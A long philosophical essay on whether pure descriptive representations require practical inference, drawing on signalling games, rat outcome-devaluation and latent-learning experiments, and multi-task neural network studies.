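Zollman's two kinds of signal are extremes, and many real signals fall between them. Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, apply a signalling game to communication inside one organism and conclude that the content of pain is mostly directive. This conclusion rests on comparing what a signal reveals about the states that lead to it with what it reveals about the acts that follow.

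Claude Shannon's theory of information measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely outcomes has two. The information a signal carries about something is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about that thing.

Suppose that an animal is equally likely to have a cut on its left foot, a burn on its left foot, a cut on its right foot or a burn on its right foot. Pain in the left foot makes it keep its weight off that foot, and pain in the right foot does the same on the other side. The pain is the same for a cut as for a burn. Before the pain, there are two bits of uncertainty about the injury. Afterwards there is one, because the pain locates the injury but does not reveal its type:

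- Information about the state: 2 − 1 = 1 bit
- Information about the act: 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The two amounts are equal in bits, but the signal removes half of the uncertainty about the state and all of the uncertainty about the act. By the share of uncertainty removed, the pain is more directive than descriptive. The same calculation gives the results below for the house. When there are two guards, the figures are for one picked at random.

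| Signal | Uncertainty about the state removed | Uncertainty about the act removed |
|---|---|---|
| Bell with one guard | All | All |
| Bell with two guards | All | None |
| Cards with two guards | None | All |
| Pain in the foot | Half | All |

The result for pain depends on how finely one divides the states. If the only states are damage to the left foot and damage to the right foot, the pain removes all the uncertainty about them too, and the signal is neutral. A defender of the measure could reply that some groupings are artificial. For example, the causes of an itch include insect bites and dry skin, and perhaps all they have in common is that scratching helps. This reply is weaker for the foot, since a cut and a burn on the left foot both damage the same part of the body.

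A signal can also carry little information and still have descriptive content. Keeping weight off the left foot helps the animal only if that foot is injured, so on Millikan's theory the pain represents an injury there. This description is vague, but it can still be false. Pain that scores as mostly directive can therefore be an ordinary pushmi-pullyu state. The measure shows how closely a signal is tied to states and to acts, which is what matters on the multiple-use view, but it doesn't show what function the signal has for its consumer.

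### Whether deliberation is practical inference

The receiver's deliberation in Lewis and Huttegger's accounts need not be practical inference. If it were, these models would support Millikan, because a descriptive signal would be one whose receiver has to reason about what to do. But Huttegger uses "deliberation" for any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output. The mechanism could be a cell whose reaction to a signal depends on other conditions around it, and neither player needs beliefs or desires. Huttegger does say that reports motivate action only indirectly, because a receiver has to combine them with other reports, but such a receiver is combining facts with other facts, as Schulz's ape does.

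Chen's own game includes such a combination. In the house example, the lookout can see which gate the visitors are heading for and whether they are walking or driving, and the greeter knows whether the road is flooded. Walkers always arrive at the gate they are heading for, but a flood forces drivers to the other one. The lookout's message has two parts, a flag and a bell.

In one successful system, the flag shows whether the visitors are walking and the bell shows where they are heading. If they are walking, the greeter can tell from the message alone where to go, and Chen treats this flag as marking a command. If they are driving, the greeter must also consider the road, and Chen treats the flag as marking a report. Simulated players can learn this system by simple reinforcement. In about a third of the fully successful systems they reached, each part of the message had its own meaning.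 In the rest, one part meant nothing on its own, and the greeter could interpret it only together with the other.

Chen's aim is to explain how languages mark the difference between statements and commands, but the game also bears on Millikan's argument. A greeter who learns from urns needs eight urns, one for each combination of the four possible messages and two states of the road. She never represents what the trips are for. The payoff is outside her and only affects which balls she adds to the urns. Yet "driving, heading north" passes Chen's test for a report, because it does not settle what she does. Her behavior is a context-dependent response, which is simpler than practical inference.

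Chen acknowledges that both flags could instead be read as merely describing how the visitors are travelling. Millikan would object for a different reason. Each urn holds a ready-made response, so for this greeter the message amounts to "go north if the road is clear and south if it is flooded". That is no purer than the state of the rat that presses its lever only when it is hungry. Like the animal with the direct design, she would have to relearn every response if her job changed to avoiding the visitors.

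In *Human Minds*, by contrast, Papineau describes behaviour like the rat's as the result of "a kind of rudimentary practical inference". Suppose an animal is disposed to do something in certain conditions when it has a drive for a certain outcome, and its ancestors got that outcome by behaving this way. For Papineau, the disposition represents the fact that this behaviour in these conditions leads to the outcome, and the inference consists in the interaction of the drive, the perception and the disposition. Even fish have drives of this sort. If Papineau is right, an animal whose hunger or fear selects a use for what it sees is already making practical inferences, and his own multiple-use proposal involves them too.

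Papineau also shows how little such an inference can do. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws any apples within reach when a predator threatens it. It has the information that shaking produces apples and that thrown apples repel predators. But if a predator comes when no apples are within reach, the animal won't shake the tree, because only hunger makes it do that. The same is true if it learned the two dispositions from experience instead of inheriting them.

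To work out that it should shake the tree, the primate would have to join its two pieces of information through what they share, the apples. Millikan calls this a mediate inference. So her claim that pure representations need practical inference depends heavily on which kind of inference she means. Even a fish can satisfy the requirement if Papineau's rudimentary kind is enough. But if she requires a shared term, the primate and the flood-conscious greeter use one state in several ways without any practical inference.

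The two kinds differ less than the apple example suggests. Papineau points out that once a dog has learned that food follows a bell, it will approach when it hears the bell, although neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching a bell. The dog has combined "food follows the bell" with "approaching food leads to eating". Nearly all animals can learn such associations. Each one gives an animal one new use for a disposition it already has, but such learning is not a general means of combining facts with goals.

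### A case that would divide the two views

A creature or model that has pure descriptions but never combines a fact with a goal would count against Millikan's view. An animal that pursues several needs one at a time cannot be a clear example. If the same perception has to lead the animal to water when it is thirsty and to food when it is hungry, something in the animal must register which need is active, and Millikan can call that a representation of a goal.

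A better candidate is a state that serves many purposes at once, like the bell that both guards hear. In a comment on Schulz's essay, Bill Skaggs notes that nearly all plants and animals, and even bacteria, have circadian rhythms, in which the levels of certain molecules track the time of day. These rhythms indicate the time more reliably than light, which passing conditions can interrupt. A plant's clock might time both the opening of its flowers and the movement of its leaves without any part of the plant having to weigh the time against a goal. If the clock's state only describes the time, pure descriptions do not require practical inference in any sense of the term.

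Few people in the debate would accept that the clock's state only describes. Schulz says that an organism that simply reacts to an internal clock is still reflexive. On Millikan's account, the state both indicates the time to each process and triggers it, as the bell does for the guards. A new process could use the clock as it is, but would have to evolve its own response to each hour. By the standard used to answer Artiga, the clock's state is therefore not a pure description.

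Someone who holds the multiple-use view can reject that standard as too demanding. The two sides then agree about what the clock does and disagree only about whether to call its state a pure description. They disagree about more than wording if the defender of the multiple-use view also claims that flexible use will produce descriptions available for new purposes without inference.

One could test that claim with the greeter. Suppose the house has ten gates and she has several jobs, each of which sends her to a different place relative to the visitors. She practises most combinations of job and signal, then is tested on the rest. If her job only switches between stored responses, she has no response stored for the new combinations and will do no better than chance. If she combines the goal of the job with the location of the visitors, she will go to the right gate the first time. The multiple-use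 view needs a counterexample in which a greeter succeeds without any state that specifies the goal, and none of these signalling models contains one.

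## Experiments on whether animals combine facts with goals

Researchers have given laboratory rats a test much like the one proposed for the greeter. A rat learns in one place that pressing a lever produces food pellets, and in another that the pellets make it ill. When it returns to the lever, it has no stored response for this situation, because illness has never followed a press. If it presses less anyway, it seems to have used the pellets to connect the two lessons. Millikan would call this a mediate inference, and Papineau's imagined primate couldn't make one about its apples.

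### Criteria for a belief and a desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action must meet two criteria to be explained by a belief and a desire. As *GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, summarises them, the action meets the *belief criterion* if there is evidence that the animal knows how the action is related to its outcome, and the *desire criterion* if there is evidence that the animal wants the outcome. Experimenters can check each criterion by changing one thing at a time. For example, a rat that presses a lever for food pellets should press less if pressing stops producing pellets, or if the rat stops wanting them.

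Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, describe a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which restarted the pecking. The bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

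Allen and Bekoff had objected that animals in such experiments still get food some of the time, about 30 per cent in one experiment with chicks. That might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the food works. But the pigeon went back to pecking after it had got food by not pecking, which a belief that pecking produces food would not explain. A pushmi-pullyu state is enough to explain it, since the signal both indicates that food is coming and directs the bird to peck.

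The desire criterion is easier to meet. Hurley notes in *Making sense of animals* that animals keep approaching the place where food usually arrives even if approaching makes the food disappear. Yet rats approach the place less once the food has made them ill or they have eaten their fill of it. So a change in what an animal wants can alter its behaviour even if the animal has no belief about what the behaviour achieves.

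Heyes and Dickinson would also want more evidence about Millikan's bees. Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so their behaviour in those surroundings can look rational whether or not a belief controls it. They think only unusual situations, where the normal response no longer works, can show whether a bee's map represents anything for the bee.

### Making a reward unattractive

Adams and Dickinson published the first *outcome devaluation* experiment in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then they let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick. After several rounds, the rats were reluctant to eat the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less than rats that had no aversion to the pellets they had worked for.

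The lever produced no pellets during the test. If it had, their unpleasant taste could have punished pressing directly, and the rats would not have needed to remember what pressing used to produce. The rats still pressed the lever sometimes, and Dickinson later recalled that the experimenters had suspected this was a habit.

Later experiments gave rats a choice between two actions. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes one in which Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, using a sugar solution and pellets as the foods. After one food had made the rats ill, they reduced only the action that had produced it. Balleine and Dickinson found a similar result when rats had their fill of one food. They trained rats to press one lever for a salty solution and another for a lemon-flavoured one, then let them drink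 as much as they liked of one solution for an hour. The rats then pressed less on the lever that had produced that solution. A general loss of appetite would not explain why they preferred the other lever.

If the rat had only a state that registers the lever and directs the rat to press it when hungry, it would press as before in the illness experiments, because the lever is still there and the rat is still hungry. A pushmi-pullyu explanation has to add that the lever has become a sign of sugar, much as the pigeon's signal was a sign of food, and that rats avoid signs of foods they dislike. This is fairly plausible, because the lever and the chain are different objects in different places, and each predicts its own food. The explanation would not work for a rat that pushed a single pole left for sugar and right for pellets, if an aversion to sugar reduced only the pushes to the left.

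### Tasting the outcome again

Another finding makes the explanation by signs harder to accept. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for a sucrose solution in a single session and received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. If sucrose had simply become a signal of illness, this should have been enough to reduce pressing. But the rats pressed less only if they had a chance to taste the sucrose again before the test and discover that it now disgusted them. (Adams and Dickinson's rats had this chance, because they ate the pellets again in each later round.)

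Psychologists call this *incentive learning*: an animal learns what an outcome is worth to it in a new condition by consuming it in that condition. It happens with hunger as well. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports tests of rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry:

- A rat that was hungry at the test pressed the lever.
- A rat that was no longer hungry, but had never eaten the pellets in that state, pressed about as much.
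- A rat that was no longer hungry, and had eaten the pellets in that state, pressed less.

Unlike in Artiga's rat, where hunger simply switched pressing on, a change in hunger affected these rats' pressing only through what they had learned about the pellets. A pushmi-pullyu explanation therefore has to add a record of how good the pellets are in each condition, and a link from pressing to pellets through which that record can affect the press. Eating changes the record even when the rat is away from the lever. The rat then has two states that can change separately and that together determine what it does, which is hard to distinguish from combining a fact with a goal.

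However, Rescorla found that rats could perform an action less after one bout of illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and in one session rewarded them with sucrose. Half of the rats received lithium chloride immediately and half six hours later, which was too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first about as much. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

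So the lever or chain may well act as a sign of food when it is the last step before eating. But this doesn't explain why the first action fell only after the rats had learned the sucrose's new value. A chain of pushmi-pullyu states, like the baby's turning and sucking, doesn't explain it either, because if the first action depended only on the appeal of the second, it should have fallen whenever the second did.

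### A sudden appetite for salt

Unlike these early actions, the attraction of a signal can change without any new tasting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, squirted salt water about three times as salty as the sea into rats' mouths through a tube. Just before each squirt, a metal lever appeared and a sound played. Pressing the lever had no effect. A second lever signalled a sweet solution and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

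One night the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimic the brain's signals of salt deficiency, a condition they had never experienced. The next day, the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

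A model-free learner, which stores only how good or bad things have been, could not have done this. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains that such a learner's stored value for the salt lever would still have been negative, because the lever had never signalled anything pleasant. Preferences of the kind Spurrett describes would not explain the change either if they rest only on such values. The rats must have learned that the lever signalled salt in particular, not just something unpleasant.

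A pushmi-pullyu explanation also requires that the rat's state identifies salt, and that salt deficiency makes salt and its signs attractive without learning. Both assumptions are plausible. Wild animals often run short of salt, so evolution could have provided the response, and hunger switches on sucking in rat pups in a similar way. The state would then have two ready-made uses, making the rat retreat and making it approach, fewer than a chimpanzee has for a leaf.

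The rats' behaviour also makes little sense as an attempt to get salt, because the metal was not salty and pressing the lever had never produced salt. So the experiment gives good evidence of wanting, but none that the rats believed their actions would get them what they wanted. This is a large part of how it differs from the incentive learning experiments, where the rats had to change a trained action.

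The contrast is not perfect. Dayan and Berridge cite older experiments in which rats that suddenly needed salt also worked for things they had earlier associated with it. Perhaps an inborn appetite for salt means rats don't need to taste it first, as they do with sucrose or pellets.

### Habits after long practice

Rats can stop adjusting an action to the value of its outcome. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains that after long practice, rats often keep pressing a lever for pellets they would refuse to eat. In some procedures this happens after about 360 rewarded presses. Researchers call such pressing a habit and usually explain it by a direct link between the rat's surroundings and the action.

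A pushmi-pullyu representation is enough to explain the habit. The rat's state registers the chamber where pressing has produced food and directs it to press. We still need to explain why a rat that used to take the outcome into account stops doing so. Comparing the resources required by the designs for an animal among ten landmarks suggests an answer. A general combiner saves resources when an animal faces many combinations of facts and goals, but when one combination comes up every day, a direct link takes fewer resources to use. According to Bouton, habits leave attention free for other things. They also don't erase what the rat knew before, since an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make its pressing depend on the outcome's value again.

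Long practice does not always produce a habit. Bouton and colleagues trained rats to press a lever for pellets during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had an aversion to the pellets. They had earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When the experimenters made sure that rats could earn one during every tone, a habit did develop. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to an action when its reward is predictable.

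In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) varied how often rewards became available and how many the rats earned. In each of two experiments, 24 rats trained for 15 days with two levers that appeared in turn. A press could earn a reward every 15 seconds on average on a rich schedule, and every 90 seconds on a lean one. The table shows whether an aversion to one of the rewards reduced pressing for it.

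| Schedule | About 470 rewards | About 1,400 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | Yes | No |
| Lean | Yes | Yes |

The rats formed a habit only when a rich schedule was combined with many rewards, so the number of rewards alone is a poor guide to whether a rat is still pursuing a goal.

Pressing can also be insensitive to the outcome before a habit forms. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats took the outcome into account after 8 days of training, but not after 2 days or 16. This would fit a rat that starts with an undivided response, learns what its action produces, and later returns to an undivided response. But the early insensitivity may depend on the procedure. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour they had just had plenty of.

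Researchers have struggled to show that people form habits in this way. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate their fill of one. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. Three later studies did not find this difference, including *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, which reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

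Some of the people who kept pressing may still have been pursuing a goal, since someone who is full can want a snack for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money instead of food, so that participants lost money by pressing for the devalued outcome. Among 107 students, the length of training made no difference, and most stopped pressing for that outcome. Those who continued were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

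The same problem can arise with rats. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that eating pellets while no longer hungry made rats press less after shorter training, but not after longer training. The effect returned when the experimenters let the rats eat more of the pellets while not hungry. The apparent habit was partly due to the rats having too little experience of the pellets' lower value in that state.

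A shift from flexible to inflexible behaviour also doesn't show that an animal once had a belief about its action. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) describes rats that came to prefer a flavour because it was mixed with something nutritious, such as sugar. Filling them up with the sugar beforehand reduced the preference in some rats, but not in rats with twice as much exposure to the mixture. This change resembles the formation of a habit, but the rats didn't have to learn any action to get the flavour, so they had no belief about an action to lose.

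### Learning a maze before it contains food

In the experiments described so far, the rats learned about things that already mattered to them. Blaisdell describes a 1930 study in which Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik tested whether rats also learn without a reward. Three groups of rats ran through a maze with many dead ends. One group found food at the end every time, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh run on. On the twelfth run, the third group made far fewer wrong turns, and it soon did at least as well as the group that had always found food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, because the rats had learned the maze during the earlier runs without yet showing it.

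Blaisdell thinks the study is weaker evidence than outcome devaluation. The rats found the food in the maze, so the food could have strengthened the correct turns directly, without the rats needing to represent a goal. However, it is hard to see how one meal could have corrected a long series of turns unless the rats had already learned a lot about the route.

Anyone who explains the result with pushmi-pullyu representations must also claim, as Millikan does in her reply about affordances, that rats record where paths lead before they need to use them. This is quite plausible, because rats have always benefited from knowing their way around. The experiment therefore does not show that rats store kinds of information they have never had a use for.

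Tolman and Henry Gleitman found something closer to that in 1949. Their rats could find food at either end of a T-shaped maze. One end was always dark and the other always lit, but both held the same amount of food. The experimenters then gave the rats electric shocks in a dark room elsewhere. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the dark end. They had learned which end was dark when it made no difference to their reward, and later combined this with what they had learned in the other room, with darkness as the middle term connecting the two.

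To explain the rats' choice without inference, we would have to suppose that the path to the dark end reminded them of darkness, and that this was enough to frighten them off. Papineau's dog, which approaches when it hears a bell that signals food, combines two associations in much the same way. An explanation by association is plausible for a choice between two paths, but it makes the difference between association and inference quite small, because both depend on something the two lessons have in common to link them.

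### Steps with no value of their own

In practical inference, people often arrive at a step they don't want for its own sake, such as looking for scissors to open a parcel. Some animals seem to take such steps. In a troop of about 1,000 rhesus monkeys, one monkey learned to open coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and throwing them onto it. New Caledonian crows can use one tool to get another.

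Sceptics explain these cases by trial and error, or by a series of ready-made responses, each triggered by its own cue. Experimenters have sometimes trained animals on the steps one at a time, which makes the second explanation more likely. They can test it by making the final reward unattractive and seeing whether the animal still takes the first step. If that step depends on its cue and not on the goal, the animal should still take it. Experimenters gave a simple version of this test to the rats that pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the rats pulled the chain less once they had learned that the sucrose was disgusting.

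Innovation is harder to explain by a chain, because the animal has not practised the steps. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, discusses birds that bend material into hooks, and argues that individual innovation requires an animal to represent something that does not yet exist and combine this representation with a goal. Alternatively, evolution or social learning may already have produced the combination, so that the individual bird only has to carry it out. Hegarty's main conclusion is that if animals innovate by practical reasoning, they are probably self-conscious.

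A pushmi-pullyu explanation of hook-bending would have to add a tendency to bend things and an ability to notice when the result is useful. That could explain why a bird succeeds after a lot of playing with wire, but it would be less convincing for a bird that made a hook on its first attempt and only when it needed one.

### Whether the rats know facts

The evidence is consistent with Millikan's 1995 claim that pure representations require practical inference, but it is not a demanding test of that claim. The rats in the salt experiment changed their behaviour towards the lever at once, without any reasoning about how to get salt. If they relied on an inborn response to signs of salt, their state was not a pure description, so they are not a counterexample. The rats that learned what sucrose was worth are not a counterexample either, because they did combine what they knew with what they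 wanted.

It is also doubtful that these rats had pure descriptions. Knowing that pressing gets sucrose is knowing how to get sucrose. The rat can act on this knowledge or not, depending on how much it values sucrose, but the experiments do not show that it can use the knowledge for anything unrelated to pressing. A rat could therefore meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria with only know-how, and their belief criterion requires less than Millikan's concept of belief does. Hurley describes such abilities as islands of practical rationality. An animal may be able to pursue one end by various means in some contexts but be unable to reason with what it knows in others.

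The devaluation experiments fit Millikan's 2025 suggestion that mice learn only how to do things, provided that know-how can include a representation of what an action produces. A simple link between stimulus and response would not explain the results, because the rats changed an action they had learned before the outcome lost its appeal. The experiments also suggest that reasoning about what to do can come before knowledge of facts.

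Two of the results from Tolman's laboratory fit Millikan's theory less well. In one experiment, rats found bran mash at the end of a maze on nine runs and less appealing sunflower seeds on the tenth. On the eleventh run, they ran more slowly than rats that had only ever found seeds. They had evidently noticed that the food was not what they expected, which is a limited form of the check that Millikan reserves for human judgement. Still, the conflict concerned food they had just reached, so success in action could have revealed it.

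The rats that learned which end of the maze was dark are harder to fit into Millikan's theory, because the lighting made no difference to what they could gain. Millikan could reply that darkness offers rats cover, so even an unused dark place is somewhere to hide. That reply is reasonable for darkness, but it would not work for a feature that had never mattered to rats, such as a pattern on the wall.

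## What the argument predicts for networks trained on many goals

Artificial neural networks allow a cleaner test of Millikan's argument than rats do, although she does not apply it to them herself. One can always suspect that a fact that seems useless to a rat once mattered to its ancestors, but a network has no ancestors, and researchers choose every goal they train it on.

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units to make the outputs more successful. Millikan's argument applies to networks only if training can stand in for natural selection. Selection preserves states that have proved useful, and training similarly tends to preserve the connections that produce an internal state if that state has helped to earn rewards or reduce errors. The parallel is imperfect, because training changes one network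 in small steps instead of selecting among many that reproduce, but it is close enough to suggest that a network will learn to use facts apart from goals only where training rewards combining the two in new ways.

### Three predictions

Suppose that a network steers a hospital robot, whose camera shows where the linen trolley is. The argument gives three predictions:

1. Training on one fixed goal does not favour separating facts from that goal.
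2. Training on many goals that depend on the same facts does favour it.
3. Facts that no trained goal uses stay unusable for new goals, unless training has rewarded that kind of reuse.

The first prediction concerns a robot that only ever fetches the trolley. It can do this with a pushmi-pullyu state, like the hen's call, that arises when the trolley is on the left and makes the robot turn left. The network could instead have one state for the trolley's position and another for the goal of fetching it, but the goal would never vary, so the robot would move in exactly the same way. Training that responds only to the robot's moves therefore can't favour either arrangement, although a network might end up with separate states by accident.

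Now suppose the robot must sometimes fetch the trolley, sometimes avoid it, and sometimes lead a nurse to it. The same position requires a different move in each job. The network could still learn a response for every pairing of position and job, like the animal with the direct design, and this will earn the full reward if there are only a few pairings. With more positions and jobs, representing the position and the job separately uses fewer resources.

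The trolley's colour illustrates the third prediction. If no job depends on the colour, training does nothing to preserve information about it or to connect that information to the units that choose the robot's moves. Training may do nothing to remove the information either, so some could survive, just as an animal's eyes take in more than it has a use for. The prediction is only that the robot won't be able to act on the colour when a new job first requires it. An exception would be training that keeps adding jobs that depend on previously useless facts, because it would reward storing what Millikan calls dead facts in case they are needed.

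### Changing the goal, then changing the facts

Researchers can test the network by changing the goal while keeping the facts fixed, and then changing the facts while keeping the goal fixed. As with the greeter who has several jobs, the network practises most combinations and faces the rest only in the test. If the trolley has ten possible positions and the robot has six jobs, researchers could train the network on 50 of the 60 pairings, making sure that every position and every job appears, then stop the training and test it on the other ten.

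In the first half of the test, the robot has to avoid the trolley in a place where it has practised fetching the trolley but never avoiding it. In the second half, the robot sees the trolley move while it is doing one job, and has to take the new position into account in all its other jobs. The researchers should choose pairings of position and job that need a different action from the most similar pairings in training, or the network could succeed by imitation.

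If a network passes both halves, it can use the fact and the goal separately, but it doesn't have to store them in separate places. Suppose one unit's activity is the sum of two quantities and another's is their difference. When the quantities are 5 and 3, the activities are 8 and 2. Both units respond to both quantities, so damage to either unit would corrupt both quantities. Yet the next layer can recover the first quantity by adding the two activities and halving, and the second by subtracting and halving. If the first quantity rises to 7, the activities become 10 and 4, and the second quantity still comes out as 3.

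A network can store facts and goals in separate places without being able to use them separately. The frog has separate channels for prey and threats, but each guides only one kind of behaviour. To find out whether a network has separated facts from goals, we should test what it can do with one when the other changes, much as some philosophers ask whether an animal can detach part of a signal.

### What long-term goals require

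Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its surroundings. The model consists of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each other state. These probabilities are the same whatever the agent's goal, so they are the kind of fact that an agent could use in pursuing many goals.

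The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions, always sees which state it is in and does not choose at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of steps to achieve now, next or eventually, or several such sequences joined by "or". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent's chance must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

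The agent's choices between two bets then reveal the probabilities. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of the robot's pushes. The robot can press a red button to bet that the door will open more than *k* times in ten pushes, or a green button to bet that it will open at most *k* times. The chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent, and of more than seven, 38 per cent. So a perfect agent presses red when *k* is 6 or less and green when it is 7 or more. An observer who knows only where the agent switches can work out that the door's chance of opening is between about 65 and 74 per cent. Bets on a longer series of pushes narrow the range.

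In general, if the true probability is *p*, the observer's estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

When *p* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle depth 201. At depth 201, the error is still at most 0.1 for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as a perfect one. Agents that pursue long-term goals therefore have to get the facts right even if they often fail.

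The second prediction does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If the robot needs the door to be open after its next move, it only has to know that pushing works better than pulling. Pushing is the best choice whether the chances of success are 90 and 80 per cent or 20 and 10 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is perfect at immediate goals, its choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities. Having many goals is therefore not enough for the second prediction to hold, since a robot could have thousands of immediate goals and need to know only the best action for each. The goals must also depend on the facts in ways that a ranking of actions cannot capture.

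Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. This held even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem is weaker evidence for separation than it may seem because, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that an agent's choices encode a model but not that the agent uses one to plan. An agent with a table of ready-made responses could also satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and an observer could work out the probabilities from the table. Similarly, the 40 links in the animal with the direct design reveal a good deal about where the water is, but the animal cannot use that information to meet a fifth need.

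For a world with 20 states and five actions, a table for the bets in the proof would need roughly 100,000 entries at depth 50, which a computer could store easily. A table for every possible goal would be far larger. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that the result still holds if the agent can handle only goals with at most two alternatives, but the number of even these goals grows exponentially with depth. So the theorem gives a reason to expect separation only if we also assume that the network is too small to store such a table, which is the argument from saving resources again.

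Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to worlds that the agent cannot fully observe. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, its choices can reveal how the world works. The agent uses its knowledge of the probabilities once, to choose a bet at the start, and then moves at random until the relevant situation has come up often enough. Its success depends on the true states, so it can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If its goals concerned only what it could observe, it might not need to know the underlying world.

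This bears on the third prediction. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) generalizes the point by proving similar results for agents that only have to do well on average, and also shows what they must remember. Suppose two past sequences of events end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each clearly better in its own case. An agent that confuses the two sequences will do badly on at least one. For example, if the robot receives its job in the morning and nothing it sees later indicates which job it is, it has to keep a record of the job. But no such theorem can require an agent to register a difference that its goals never test. Strictly, this shows that training need not make unused facts available, though it may still sometimes do so.

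An experiment with mazes does not support the prediction more directly, because the agent's training goals did not determine which parts of the maze it had experienced. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, devised a way to check an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door where an agent's model had passed the check, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often went round in circles when its task was to write on the paper. It had learned the maze from a limited number of random steps, so it lacked experience of some places.

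### Networks that perform several tasks at once

Experiments on networks that learn to sort things support the first two predictions more directly. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, gave networks a scrambled version of five variables, which one can think of as a berry's colour, shape and other properties. Each task was a yes-or-no question, such as whether the berry was edible, whose answer depended on a combination of the variables.

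After training on one task, the network's internal states varied along a single dimension, the one that mattered for the answer. With two tasks, they began to vary along two. Once there were at least as many tasks as variables, the states represented all five variables in a reusable form. Johnston and Fusi checked this by training a simple reader, which computes a weighted sum of the units' activities, on half of the possible cases and finding that it also worked on the other half. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) likewise reports that variables separate without special encouragement when networks learn several tasks, and that an ordinary network may keep only the few factors its current task requires.

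The number of tasks affects what a network must represent. If a network has to report its confidence that the sum of two quantities is above zero, that confidence indicates roughly how large the sum is, but not how large either quantity is. A second task that depends on their difference provides the information needed to estimate each one. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a general version of this for networks that combine noisy evidence over time. If a network's confidence is always exactly right, and there are at least as many suitably different tasks as variables, then its internal state must encode the best estimate of every variable. The noise is essential because without it the network could be certain of each answer without encoding how far a case was from the boundary between answers.

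Vafidis and colleagues trained a reader on three quarters of the possible cases and tested it on the remaining quarter. It accounted for about 96 per cent of the variation in that quarter, compared with 97 per cent when it was trained on all the cases. Results were poor when there were fewer tasks than variables. The networks made the variables separately usable even though many single units responded to both variables in a pair, as in the sum-and-difference example.

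These results favour the flexible-use view more than Millikan's. The networks produce all their answers at once through separate outputs, each of which responds in its own fixed way, and nothing inside the networks registers a goal. The outputs resemble the guards who all hear the same bell. But unlike a new guard, a reader for a new task does not have to learn the response to every case separately, because what it learns from some cases carries over to the rest.

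Millikan could reply that researchers have to attach and train the new reader, whereas an animal with a new goal has to use what it already has. This reply has some force, because Vafidis and colleagues note that variables typically do not separate in networks that perform one task at a time, with the context determining which task. An animal that looks for water when it is thirsty and for food when it is hungry is more like those networks. So the evidence for the second prediction is good when many consumers use the same facts at once, but weaker when one consumer switches between goals.

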